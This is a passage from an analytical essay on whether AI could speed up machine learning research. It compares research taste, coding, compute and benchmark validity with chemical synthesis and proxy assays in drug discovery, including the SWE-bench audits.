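These two trends can coexist because progress on a task usually slows as the easy improvements run out. Suppose an expert reaches 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40, while a model reaches 1.0 after 20 hours and 1.1 after 40. The model needs half as much computing to match the expert's final result, but its own final result is only 10% better. Whether that is a large advance depends on the purpose. A laboratory that runs the same kind of experiment all year would value the saved computing, but one that needs a result beyond anything experts can reach would care more about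 the final result.

The figure of 2.3 is also less certain than the trend. With only eight tasks, results on one or two can shift the average a great deal, and Jaffe and Sherburn say they trust the trend more than any single model's value. They compare the newest models with the earlier Opus 5.0 and then convert the result into expert units, which can introduce further error. However, the comparison favours the humans, because the baseline uses the best human attempt on each task while the model's figure averages all its attempts.

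Some of the experts' working habits also gave them an advantage. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated experiments. It also tended to bundle several training runs together, whereas the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

Spending more on the model's reasoning may help. In one version, Opus 5.0 had to keep working between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It began recording numerical predictions and conditions for stopping a run early. Its compute efficiency rose 1.38-fold at 53% higher cost, though the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) is consistent with no improvement.

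The choice of tasks probably matters most. Jaffe and Sherburn picked problems with clear scores that usually take under ten minutes to compute. When they withheld the scoring method and the validation data in four altered tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. Four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop, and the experts never attempted the altered versions. Still, the result suggests some of the measured taste depends on having a trustworthy score to work towards.

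### Ideas that look better on paper

A written research proposal is a proxy, much like a computed estimate of how well a molecule fits a protein. Both are easy to score but leave out most of what will decide the result. In a study with more than 100 language-processing researchers, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2025) found that people rated a language model's research ideas as novel, but that language models were unreliable judges of such ideas. When Si and colleagues later had researchers carry out proposals, the model's ideas lost the lead they had held over human ideas on paper.

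Better predictions could reduce the problem, because a researcher who already knows an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested models' predictions on 1,173 experiments from four of their tasks. Each model read a description of the experiment, along with earlier experiments from the same attempt and their scores, and predicted the new score. The researchers divided the size of each error by the typical change between consecutive scores in that attempt.

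Using the last score as the prediction gave an average error of 0.608. Even a perfect predictor would be off by at least 0.211, because scores vary when the same experiment is repeated. Models have closed about half the gap, which implies an error of roughly 0.4. This is two-fifths of the usual difference from one experiment to the next, which is large when choosing between two promising changes. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

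The error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year, so better prediction probably doesn't explain much of the sudden acceleration in compute multipliers.

Picking the better of several ideas may be easier than predicting an exact score. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that AI systems sometimes predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will succeed. This is compatible with the weak results for judging novelty, because recognising which ideas will work is a different skill from recognising which are new.

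### How varied the ideas are

TasteVal also gives some evidence on originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four groups. "Tuned" submissions adjusted a known recipe, "composed" ones combined published methods, "modified" ones changed the structure of a published method, and "invented" ones contained a component with no precedent in the literature. None of the 540 submissions counted as invented, nor did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful attempts.

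The human experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% were composed and 8% were modified. The tasks may have rewarded skilled recombination, or 40 chip-hours may have been too little to try anything riskier. As models improved, their submissions became more like the experts'. Most submissions from attempts with a multiplier below 0.5 were tuned, while most from attempts above it were composed.

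Original ideas can still lack variety. If a hundred competent combinations all follow the same line of thought, most of the benefit of generating a hundred is lost. Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality*, found something similar in scheduling problems, where the best of 20 random proposals beat the best of 20 from a very small language model about half the time. Frontier models may do better, but if many laboratories take their ideas from the same few models, their proposals could become more alike even as each one improves. Using several models, as EvoMap does, helps only to the extent that the models differ.

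Limited novelty is also a problem in molecular design. *AI‐Driven Synthesis in Medicinal Chemistry* lists limited structural novelty as a weakness of Exscientia's early candidates. It attributes some failures of AI-designed drugs partly to favouring molecules that are easy to make over novel ones. INS018_055 is a partial exception, since Ren and colleagues predict that it reaches deeper into TNIK's pocket than earlier inhibitors.

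### Why research ideas have no synthesis test

Ease of synthesis can narrow chemists' choices, but it also gives them a filter that machine learning researchers lack. A molecule must obey the rules of chemistry, and software can check many of those rules immediately. According to *AI‐Driven Synthesis in Medicinal Chemistry*, one system of checks and expert-written prompts raised the share of valid molecules in a language model's output from about 3% to 83%.

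Chemists also need a way to make the molecule. Planning programs get about 70–75% of single reaction steps right, and the review concludes that roughly one proposed route in four fails. That looks optimistic for longer routes, because if each step independently has a 75% chance of working, a five-step route has only a 24% chance (0.75⁵). Chemists can catch some of these errors by inspection, and they discover the rest in the laboratory when they don't get the product.

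Research ideas face no test comparable to chemical synthesis, because programmers can turn almost any proposal into code that runs and produces a score, even if the reasoning behind it makes no sense. TasteVal's monitor rejects descriptions that are too vague to implement, and EvoMap's reviewers consider whether an experiment could isolate the proposed effect. These checks can remove some bad ideas, but unlike a failed synthesis, they depend on a language model's judgment of a text.

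Chemistry's filter saves researchers from testing impossible candidates but does not help them find effective ones, and most molecules that chemists can make are useless as drugs. Machine learning researchers need good judgment earlier than chemists do, because they can otherwise use as much computing on a senseless idea as on a good one.

In machine learning research, the nearest equivalent to a molecule that chemists cannot make is an experiment that a laboratory cannot afford to run. Researchers can often try the idea on a smaller model instead, whereas a simpler molecule is a different drug candidate. The smaller experiment may mislead them, though, as Moonshot AI found when the early advantage of the Muon optimizer shrank in larger models.

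## Code and computing power compared with chemical synthesis

In machine learning, the counterpart of chemical synthesis is writing a program and running it to train a model. AI has made the writing much faster, but a training run takes about as long whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

### How much code AI now writes

According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of its approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. Google says AI wrote 25% of its new code in October 2024, 50% a year later and 75% in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Both companies sell AI coding tools, and no outsider has checked their figures.

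A share of code is also a poor measure of speed. If AI writes 80% of a company's code, total output may have grown fivefold while engineers write as much as before, or it may be unchanged while engineers write a fifth as much. Some other company figures measure speed more directly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a report by Anthropic staff that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says that agents and engineers finished a complex code migration six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier, as Singh reports in *75% of all new code at Google is AI-generated, Sundar Pichai says*. But more code isn't always better, and a migration is unusually well defined. Pichai has since said that the AI-written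 percentage has lost its relevance and that Google now tracks productivity and quality, according to Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz sentido no Google*.

Published examples of AI speeding up the runs themselves are more modest. In 2025 Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1% (Whitfill and Wu, 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*). Newer systems may have done better, but some of these savings have a limit. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a chip program already running at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed.

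Better training methods save far more. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. The estimate dates from 2024, so it mostly reflects the work of human researchers. The savings do little to shorten the largest training runs, because developers use them to train more capable models.

### From written code to released software

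Faster coding doesn't automatically produce more finished work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They used Microsoft's records to find when each developer first used an AI tool, then compared that developer's output with that of a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier.

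The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that complete a task alone. Developers who had adopted all three wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code. Their commits, which are bundles of related changes, rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and their releases of finished software by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps during the apps' first three months.

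They attribute the pattern to the human work that remains between writing code and releasing it, such as reviewing changes. Their data fit a model in which AI output is a poor substitute for this work, so even unlimited code would increase releases by only a finite amount.

The study is good evidence that a large gain in coding can shrink by the end of a process, but weaker evidence about the size of the effect in machine learning research. More of the gain might survive there, because an experiment doesn't need to become a product and researchers can throw the code away once they have the result. But an experiment needs a training run, which most software releases don't, so a shortage of chips could reduce gains that an app developer would keep. The developers also chose when to adopt the tools, and may have done so just as they were becoming busier. Matching and placebo tests make this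 less likely but can't rule it out. The study also doesn't directly measure software quality, and it leaves out companies' internal software, which would include most of the code inside an AI laboratory.

### Where the computing power goes

Once the code exists, researchers need chips to run it. Experimental compute is the computing power a developer uses for research runs rather than for the final training of a released model. The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation, which used press reports of documents OpenAI had shown investors. The reports put OpenAI's 2024 costs at $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research spending spread over several years for accounting purposes. Epoch AI assumed the period was two years, so it doubled the research figure to $2 billion and added the training costs for a total of $5 billion.

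It then estimated that OpenAI had spent about $500 million, or about 10% of the total, on the final training runs of the models it released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the analysis for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public.

Two other teams could count chip-hours instead of estimating costs. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the computing used for Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 3,534 runs used to develop Moshi, a speech model that the French laboratory Kyutai built in nine months.

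| Developer | What the figure covers | Share outside final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | R&D compute spending, 2024 | About 90% |
| Z.ai | R&D compute spending, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | About 88% |
| MiniMax | R&D compute spending, late 2024 to late 2025 | About 77% |
| Allen Institute for AI | Chip-hours for Olmo 3, without data generation | 82% |
| Kyutai | Chip-hours for Moshi, without its language model | Over 96% |

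The OpenAI figure is rough. GPT-4.5, probably the largest run of the period, would have cost about $130 million on Epoch AI's low assumptions and $1.2 billion on its high ones. Even the high figure is less than a quarter of the $5 billion, so final training was very likely a minority of the total. But the remaining 90% covers synthetic training data and models that OpenAI never released, as well as experiments. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the calculations would be lower than their share of the spending.

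Development took most of the chip-hours at every stage of building Olmo 3. Its share was 68.5% in pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text, and over 91% in every later stage. The pretraining share was lower because the final run was so large. One of the later stages is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. *Olmo 3* (2025), the team's technical report, explains that the theory here is less developed, so the team had to find good settings by running multiple experiments. The report puts the cost of the 56 days of work on the flagship model at $2.75 million, based on $2 per chip-hour. At that rate, the 6.85 million chip-hours of development for the whole family would have cost about $13.7 million.

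New designs need even more experiments. Moshi's language model was fairly standard, and Kyutai used about 6.5 times as much computing on it as its final training needed. For the main speech model, which had few precedents, Kyutai used about 40 times as much. Chemists similarly need more experiments to make complex molecules.

None of these shares proves that computing power is the bottleneck. A company might run many experiments simply because it learns a lot from them for the money. To tell whether compute limits progress, we need to know how progress changes when research labour grows and compute does not.

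### Ten times the labour with the same chips

Economists approach this question with a production function, a formula for how much output a given set of inputs yields. Whitfill and Wu use one with a constant elasticity of substitution:

F = [γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is effective research effort, K is experimental compute and L is research labour from people or AI systems. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute. The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. When labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ%.

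If σ is below 1, a fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on research effort however much labour the company adds. If σ is above 1, there is no ceiling, because enough labour can make up for missing compute. (At exactly 1 the formula becomes K^γ·L^(1−γ), which has no ceiling either.)

Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of each input and gives them equal weight, so γ = 0.5. AI systems then increase its research labour tenfold, but it gets no more chips. With weak substitution, at σ = 0.5,

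F = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.82

and with strong substitution, at σ = 2,

F = (0.5 + 0.5·√10)² ≈ 4.33

The gap widens as labour grows. With a hundred times the labour, research effort would be about 30 times the original under strong substitution, but 1.98 times under weak substitution, where it can never reach 2 however much labour is added.

Amdahl's law is the same formula with σ = 0.5, since it assumes that every cycle needs a fixed amount of each stage. The more general formula also covers cases where researchers can use extra labour to reduce the number of runs they need.

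The gains also depend on the weights. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If γ is set to two-thirds on that basis, the gains from a tenfold increase in labour fall to factors of 1.43 and 2.96.

In practice, compute is also growing quickly. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on it in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. In this formula, increasing both inputs tenfold increases research effort tenfold, whatever the value of σ. The elasticity matters when AI labour grows much faster than the supply of chips, which is likely if software improvements let each chip run more or better AI researchers.

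People can be the scarce input instead. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) considers a laboratory with unlimited computing in which AI can do only a share α of the research tasks. If σ is below 1, research capacity cannot exceed

L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is now human labour alone. With σ = 0.5, automating 80% of the tasks would allow at most 25 times what the people could do by themselves, and automating 90% would allow 100 times. The last few tasks that only people can do therefore have a large effect on the ceiling.

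### Why the elasticity is still unknown

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their reasoning was that a company which can easily swap labour for compute will buy much more compute when compute becomes relatively cheap. The formula implies that

ln(K/L) = σ·ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage and r the price of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute and companies respond with four times as much compute per employee, σ is 2.

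The estimate uses 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The price of computing had fallen steeply relative to wages, and companies had greatly increased their computing per employee. The resulting elasticity of substitution between computing and labor was σ = 2.58, which is strong substitution.

Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. As leading models grow, a convincing experiment may have to grow with them, so a fixed amount of compute would buy fewer useful tests. They therefore replaced K with the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models:

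E = x · (research compute / training compute)

Here x allows for learning from smaller runs, and equals 1,000 if results carry over from experiments a thousandth of the full size. On this measure, experiments had become more expensive relative to staff, yet the share of spending that went to staff fell, as if companies needed both and could not substitute one for the other. The estimated elasticity, σ, was −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

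The two versions use the same companies but produce opposite results, and it is unclear which is right. The data are also weak. Headcounts include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The ratio has probably changed. At the Allen Institute, development rose from about half of all computing in earlier work to 82% for Olmo 3.

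The higher estimate isn't very stable either. Calculating compute prices differently lowered it to 0.89, which moved it from strong to weak substitution, although the paper describes the results as qualitatively similar.

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive and suggest better tests. A company could randomly assign different amounts of labour and compute to its teams and compare their progress. This would be expensive, but varying AI labour instead of the number of people could reduce the cost. An even cheaper test would be to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be guesses, but better informed than anything outsiders can infer from headcounts.

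### How far better experiments can stretch compute

The two estimates reflect a disagreement about whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. They think the limited data rule out an explosive acceleration from software alone if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow. Low-compute experiments may reveal little about what works at much larger scales. For example, the weight growth in Muon did damage only in longer training.

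However, researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, and more research could improve the methods. Moonshot AI, for example, extrapolated the Muon optimiser's advantage from measurements at several scales before committing to a large model. In Whitfill and Wu's terms, better extrapolation would raise x, which they treat as fixed. If AI researchers could raise x tenfold, the same chips would yield ten times as many useful experiments, even if labour and experiments were perfect complements. Good judgment about which experiments to run has much the same effect, and TasteVal's compute multipliers measure part of that effect.

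In the Moshi logs, debugging and failed runs took almost 14% of the compute. If AI systems prevented all of them, the same compute would go about 1.16 times as far, a useful but small gain. Most of the compute, 71%, went to design and tuning runs that worked as intended. Just 13% of the runs accounted for nearly 89% of the compute. Skipping small experiments would therefore save very little, but answering a question with a hundred small runs instead of one large one could save a lot, if the small runs give the right answer.

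Some computing power is wasted because chips have to wait for each other. During reinforcement learning for Olmo 3, one group of chips generated the model's answers and another updated its weights. According to Morrison and colleagues, the second group sat idle about 75% of the time because generating answers took so much longer, even after considerable engineering to speed it up. AI systems that are good at programming might reduce such delays. The delay is also a bottleneck within a single run, and adding chips to the group that updates the weights would not relieve it.

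Both views are probably right about different kinds of research. Researchers can test a faster chip program in minutes and know that the gain will hold in a long training run. A change to how a model learns may need a large training run before its faults appear. More labour could therefore speed up the first kind of work considerably without more chips, but may not do the same for the second. A single value of σ for a whole company averages over both kinds, and that average would change as researchers used up the ideas that need little computing power to test.

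### Failed reactions and silent errors in code

Chemists can usually tell when a synthesis has failed. They find out that the reaction yielded too little product, or the wrong one, when they purify the product and check its structure. Nippa and colleagues include both steps in the synthesis process that laboratories are now automating. Chemists occasionally misidentify a product, but they normally have good evidence of what is in the vial before anyone tests it.

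Programs can fail visibly too, by crashing or producing a useless model. Code that runs normally but implements the wrong method is more troublesome, and Kong and colleagues list it among the common faults of AI-written research code.

It is easy to make such a mistake with weight decay in Muon. The correct update adds λ·W_old after computing UVᵀ. If the programmer instead adds it to the momentum M before the factoring step, Muon discards the strength of every direction, including the pull towards zero, so the pull no longer grows in proportion to the weights. The program still runs and the model still learns, but the weights may keep growing. The team could reasonably conclude that weight decay doesn't help Muon, when they never tested it.

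Such errors can hide good ideas as well as make bad ones look better. If 20 of 100 proposals would help and one implementation in ten has an undetected error, the team may dismiss about two of the 20. Researchers tend to recheck surprising successes more carefully than disappointments, so they may never retest those two.

We can't tell from Kyutai's logs how common this is. López-Rauhut's team counted a run as failed if its performance was too low to be useful, and a model with a subtle mistake would often pass that test. The team would then have counted the model's chip-hours as ordinary design and tuning.

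Programmers can check a program with little effort by comparing its output with a small example worked out by hand, or by confirming that it reproduces a published result before they change anything. AI agents can write such tests quickly, but an agent that has misunderstood the method may build the same misunderstanding into the test. Agents are also still unreliable at finding faults in research code. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, though it takes them hours or days.

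Faster coding could make this worse by letting more mistakes reach the computing stage, where a flawed run takes as much computing time as a correct one. A programmer who spends a week on an experiment has time to notice a mistake, but an agent that writes 50 experiments overnight can fill a laboratory's chips with runs that test the wrong thing.

### The cost of making a second one

A working program costs almost nothing to copy. Once somebody had implemented the Muon optimizer correctly, other teams could download it and use it on models thousands of times larger. A chemist can publish a synthetic route freely too, but anyone who wants the compound still has to buy the materials and carry out every step, and a slightly different molecule may need a different route. Trained models are also easy to copy, so researchers can put one on a hundred machines and run a different test on each, while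 chemists use up some of their sample in every assay.

Chips are also more flexible than most laboratory equipment. The same cluster can train a speech model one day and a language model the next, whereas a synthesis robot is limited to the reactions its hardware allows. A machine learning laboratory can therefore move computing power to a promising project within hours.

Because of this flexibility, all uses of chips compete with one another. OpenAI's 2024 compute bill included $1.8 billion for running its models, on top of the $5 billion for research and development. The AI systems that write code and plan experiments also run on chips that could run the experiments instead. With a fixed number of chips, a company that wants more AI labour has to run fewer experiments unless its models become more efficient or it takes chips from other uses. The tenfold increase in labour with unchanged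 experimental compute would therefore require at least one of those changes. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much computing power any AI company uses to run its automated researchers.

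## Benchmarks compared with proxy assays

After a training run, machine learning researchers usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that a computer can mark, to judge whether their change was an improvement. Drug researchers use assays in much the same way, to stand in for an effect on patients that they can't yet observe. Antibacterial research appears to have suffered when companies replaced slow tests of high predictive validity with fast tests of low validity. Machine learning researchers could make the same mistake if their benchmark scores predict little about how models perform outside the benchmark.

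### A model of choosing by proxy

In the model that Scannell and Bosley built, every candidate has two numbers. Y is its score on the proxy and R is its true value, such as how well a drug works in patients. Both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation across candidates, ρ, is the proxy's predictive validity. Candidates with a Y of at least y_t advance, and those with an R of at least r_t would succeed. The quality of the decision is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of advancing candidates that would succeed:

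PPV = P(Y ≥ y_t and R ≥ r_t) / P(Y ≥ y_t)

The threshold y_t also determines how much testing a company has to do. If only the top thousandth of candidates advance, the company must test about a thousand for each one it selects. In this model, the benefit of testing more candidates is that the company can be more selective.

Scannell and Bosley found that, over much of the range they examined, raising ρ by 0.1 improved the PPV more than testing ten times as many candidates, and in places more than testing 100 times as many. Scannell and colleagues later gave an example in which one candidate in 1,000 is good enough. With 10,000 tests per selected candidate, raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.5 doubles the PPV from 5% to 10%. If ρ stayed at 0.4, a company would need about 40 times as many tests to reach 10%.

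A difference of 0.1 in the correlation ρ is hard to notice. Scannell and colleagues point out that distinguishing a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence would take a sample size in the hundreds. Managers can easily count how many compounds a laboratory tests each week, so they may favour throughput even where validity matters more.

Scannell and Bosley's result depends on assuming that at most 10% of candidates would succeed and at most 10% advance, which suits early research but not late clinical trials. They usually got similar results with distributions other than the bell curve.

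Adding more tests is a poor substitute for using one good test. In one of the paper's examples, a tenth of candidates would succeed, and each test passes the tenth that score highest on it. With a single test that has a correlation of 0.9 with the true outcome, a company screens 14 candidates for each success it finds. It screens 33 with two tests if all the correlations, both between the tests and with the outcome, are 0.7, and 70 with three tests if they are all 0.6. The single test also has a higher positive predictive value (PPV) than either combination. A second test can even lower the PPV if it correlates strongly with the first but weakly with the true outcome. Agreement between two proxies is therefore weak evidence that either is valid.

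### When more tests beat a better test

Small searches are an exception to the rule that quality beats quantity. A simplified calculation, which is not in Scannell and Bosley's paper, shows where the balance changes. Suppose a team tests N candidates and advances only the one with the highest score. For a candidate with score y, the true value R follows a bell curve with mean ρy and variance 1 − ρ². If success means an R of at least 4, then

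chance of success = 1 − Φ((4 − ρy) / √(1 − ρ²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The calculation sets y at the expected best of N scores, which is about 2.51 for 100 candidates and 4.38 for 100,000. With 100 candidates and ρ = 0.5, the chosen candidate has an expected R of 1.25, with a standard deviation of 0.87. A value of 4 is then 3.17 standard deviations above what the team should expect, and the chance of reaching it is 0.08%.

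| Candidates tested | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.5, ten times as many tests | ρ = 0.6, same number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08% | 0.30% | 0.09% |
| 10,000 | 0.83% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| 100,000 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 4.3% |

With 100 candidates, running more tests helps much more than improving the test. Only about one candidate in 32,000 is a success, with an R of at least 4, so a batch of 100 has a 0.3% chance of containing one. Even a perfect test couldn't raise that chance, but a batch ten times larger would raise it about tenfold. A batch of 100,000 contains about three successes on average, and the team's main problem is recognising them, which takes a better test.

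The two options are about equal at 10,000 candidates. For an easier goal of R ≥ 2, which about one candidate in 44 meets, they are equal at about 1,000. Quality is therefore better than quantity only in a large search, and the search has to be larger when successes are rarer. Fixing y at its expected value makes all the chances somewhat too low because it ignores the possibility of an unusually high top score, but the comparisons are much the same without this simplification.

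Kyutai made 3,534 runs to develop its speech model, many of them failures or repeats. For a machine learning project of that size, a better benchmark would probably help more than extra runs in finding modest improvements, but less in finding a rare breakthrough. If AI systems let a laboratory test a hundred times as many ideas, benchmark validity would become the limiting factor for both goals. The calculation leaves out cost. Ten times as many runs need roughly ten times the computing power, but nobody knows in advance what it would cost to raise ρ by 0.1.

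### What a benchmark score predicts

The outcome a benchmark is meant to predict depends on who is using it. A customer choosing between released models wants to know how well each will do a particular job. A researcher choosing between changes to a training method wants to know which would most improve the model the company eventually releases. The same benchmark can predict one of these outcomes well and the other badly.

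One reason is that ρ depends on how different the candidates are. If true quality varies with standard deviation s and the benchmark's errors have standard deviation e, then

ρ = s / √(s² + e²)

If e is half of s across all the models released over several years, the benchmark has a ρ of 0.89. Among similar versions of one model, whose quality varies only a quarter as much, the same benchmark has a ρ of 0.45. A high correlation across all published models is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark is reliable for the close decisions that make up most research.

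Comparing models from different years can also make a design seem responsible for gains that came from the training data. In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) point out that newer models differ from older ones in both design and training data, and that developers increasingly choose data to resemble benchmark tasks. They call this problem a threat to internal validity, which concerns whether a change caused the result.

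They distinguish it from construct validity, which is whether an experiment measures what researchers care about. In their example, researchers studying how much private information a model leaks often fine-tune it on the private data several times over, because retraining it from scratch would cost too much. In ordinary pretraining, a model usually sees each text once and tends to forget what it saw early on. Repeated fine-tuning therefore exaggerates the leak. The screens on isolated bacterial proteins had a similar fault.

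Developers sometimes predict a model's full benchmark score by running it on a small subset of the tasks. König and colleagues cite evidence that these predictions fail for the most capable models, where developers need them most.

A laboratory could estimate ρ for one of its own benchmarks by making a set of training changes, scoring each resulting model on the benchmark, and then measuring the outcome itself. For a coding model, experienced programmers could review its work without knowing the scores and decide what they would accept. The set should include changes that scored badly, since otherwise the laboratory would never discover good ideas that score badly on its benchmark. Drug companies rarely learn how well a rejected compound would have worked, but a machine learning laboratory can follow up a rejected idea whenever it has spare computing capacity.

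Estimating the correlation precisely would take a lot of data. With 30 training changes and a measured correlation of 0.5, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 0.17 to 0.73. Narrowing it to within 0.1 either way would take about 220 changes. If the outcome is the quality of a full-scale model, no laboratory can afford to train 220 of them, so laboratories have to rely on smaller models that may behave differently.

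### The SWE-bench audits

Even a widely used benchmark can mark good work as wrong. SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether AI systems can fix problems in real software. Each task comes from an issue reported in one of 12 public Python projects and later fixed by a human programmer. The model receives the report and the code from before that fix. Its own fix must pass two sets of hidden tests, one for the reported problem and one to check that everything else still works.

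Some of the original tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each task, and in August 2024 published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on this set too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and that the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

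Its auditors took 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers examine each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One test tried to import a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered only the last of three problems that the original programmer had fixed together, but the tests covered all three.

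The auditors chose tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4% applies only to those tasks. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. If those 82 were the only flawed tasks and a model could not pass them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, only about 3 points above 80.9%. The audit was also likely to miss weak tests that let bad solutions pass, because it examined only frequent failures.

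If every model fails the same 82 flawed tasks, all the scores are too low but the ranking is still right. The ranking can change if some models have memorized the answers, and OpenAI found signs that they have. Its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly call for, and the model recalled in its reasoning which software version had introduced it.

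OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks.

Memorization can put a weaker model ahead of a stronger one. In an invented example, one model solves 376 of the 418 sound tasks and fails all 82 flawed ones, for a score of 75.2%. A second model solves only 360 of the sound tasks but passes 31 flawed ones from memory. It scores 78.2% and ranks higher, although it is worse at fixing software.

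Epoch AI also labels the benchmark flawed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which is useful support because OpenAI competes on the benchmark. OpenAI recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited this benchmark too, using an automatic filter that picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%), and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

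These figures imply that, even on the agents' lower count, at least 7.7% of all tasks were both broken and passed by models, since 80.3% and 27.4% add up to 107.7%. Tests that let incomplete fixes through account for at most 4.1% on the same count. Models presumably passed the rest by guessing or remembering requirements that the instructions had left out or got wrong.

Both audits compare the tests with engineers' reading of the task, so they don't show how often a project's maintainers would accept a fix that passes. A maintainer might reject a fix that passes every test because it is hard to read or clashes with plans for the project. OpenAI points to its GDPval benchmark as closer to this standard. In GDPval, professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade each solution as a whole. This kind of grading costs far more than running automatic tests, and a laboratory could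 not easily do it for thousands of experiments.

### Do good benchmarks retire themselves?

Scannell and Bosley used their model to suggest an explanation for Eroom's law. A disease model is a cell culture or sick animal that stands in for patients. One with high validity leads to good drugs. Once those drugs are cheap and widely used, companies have little reason to look for more, so they stop using that disease model. A poor disease model yields few good drugs, and the disease remains a problem, so researchers keep using the model because they have nothing better. The average validity of the disease models in use therefore falls over time, even if no individual model gets worse.

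Scannell and colleagues give stomach acid and cancer as examples. Laboratory models of acid secretion led to drugs so effective that they left little to improve on. The US National Cancer Institute began routine screening on two lines of mouse leukaemia cells in 1955 and switched to 60 human cell lines in 1985. The cells grew quickly, so the screens favoured drugs that kill fast-growing cells. Those drugs can cure childhood leukaemia, but they are much less effective against slower cancers, such as colon tumours that take ten weeks or more to double in size. Researchers kept using fast-growing cells after 2000 to choose drugs aimed at particular cancer genes, and from 2000 to 2015 cancer drugs failed in trials more often than drugs in any other major field.

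This is a hypothesis. Nobody has measured how average validity changed over the decades, and another explanation fits the same examples. Excess stomach acid may be easier than cancer to reproduce in a laboratory and to treat.

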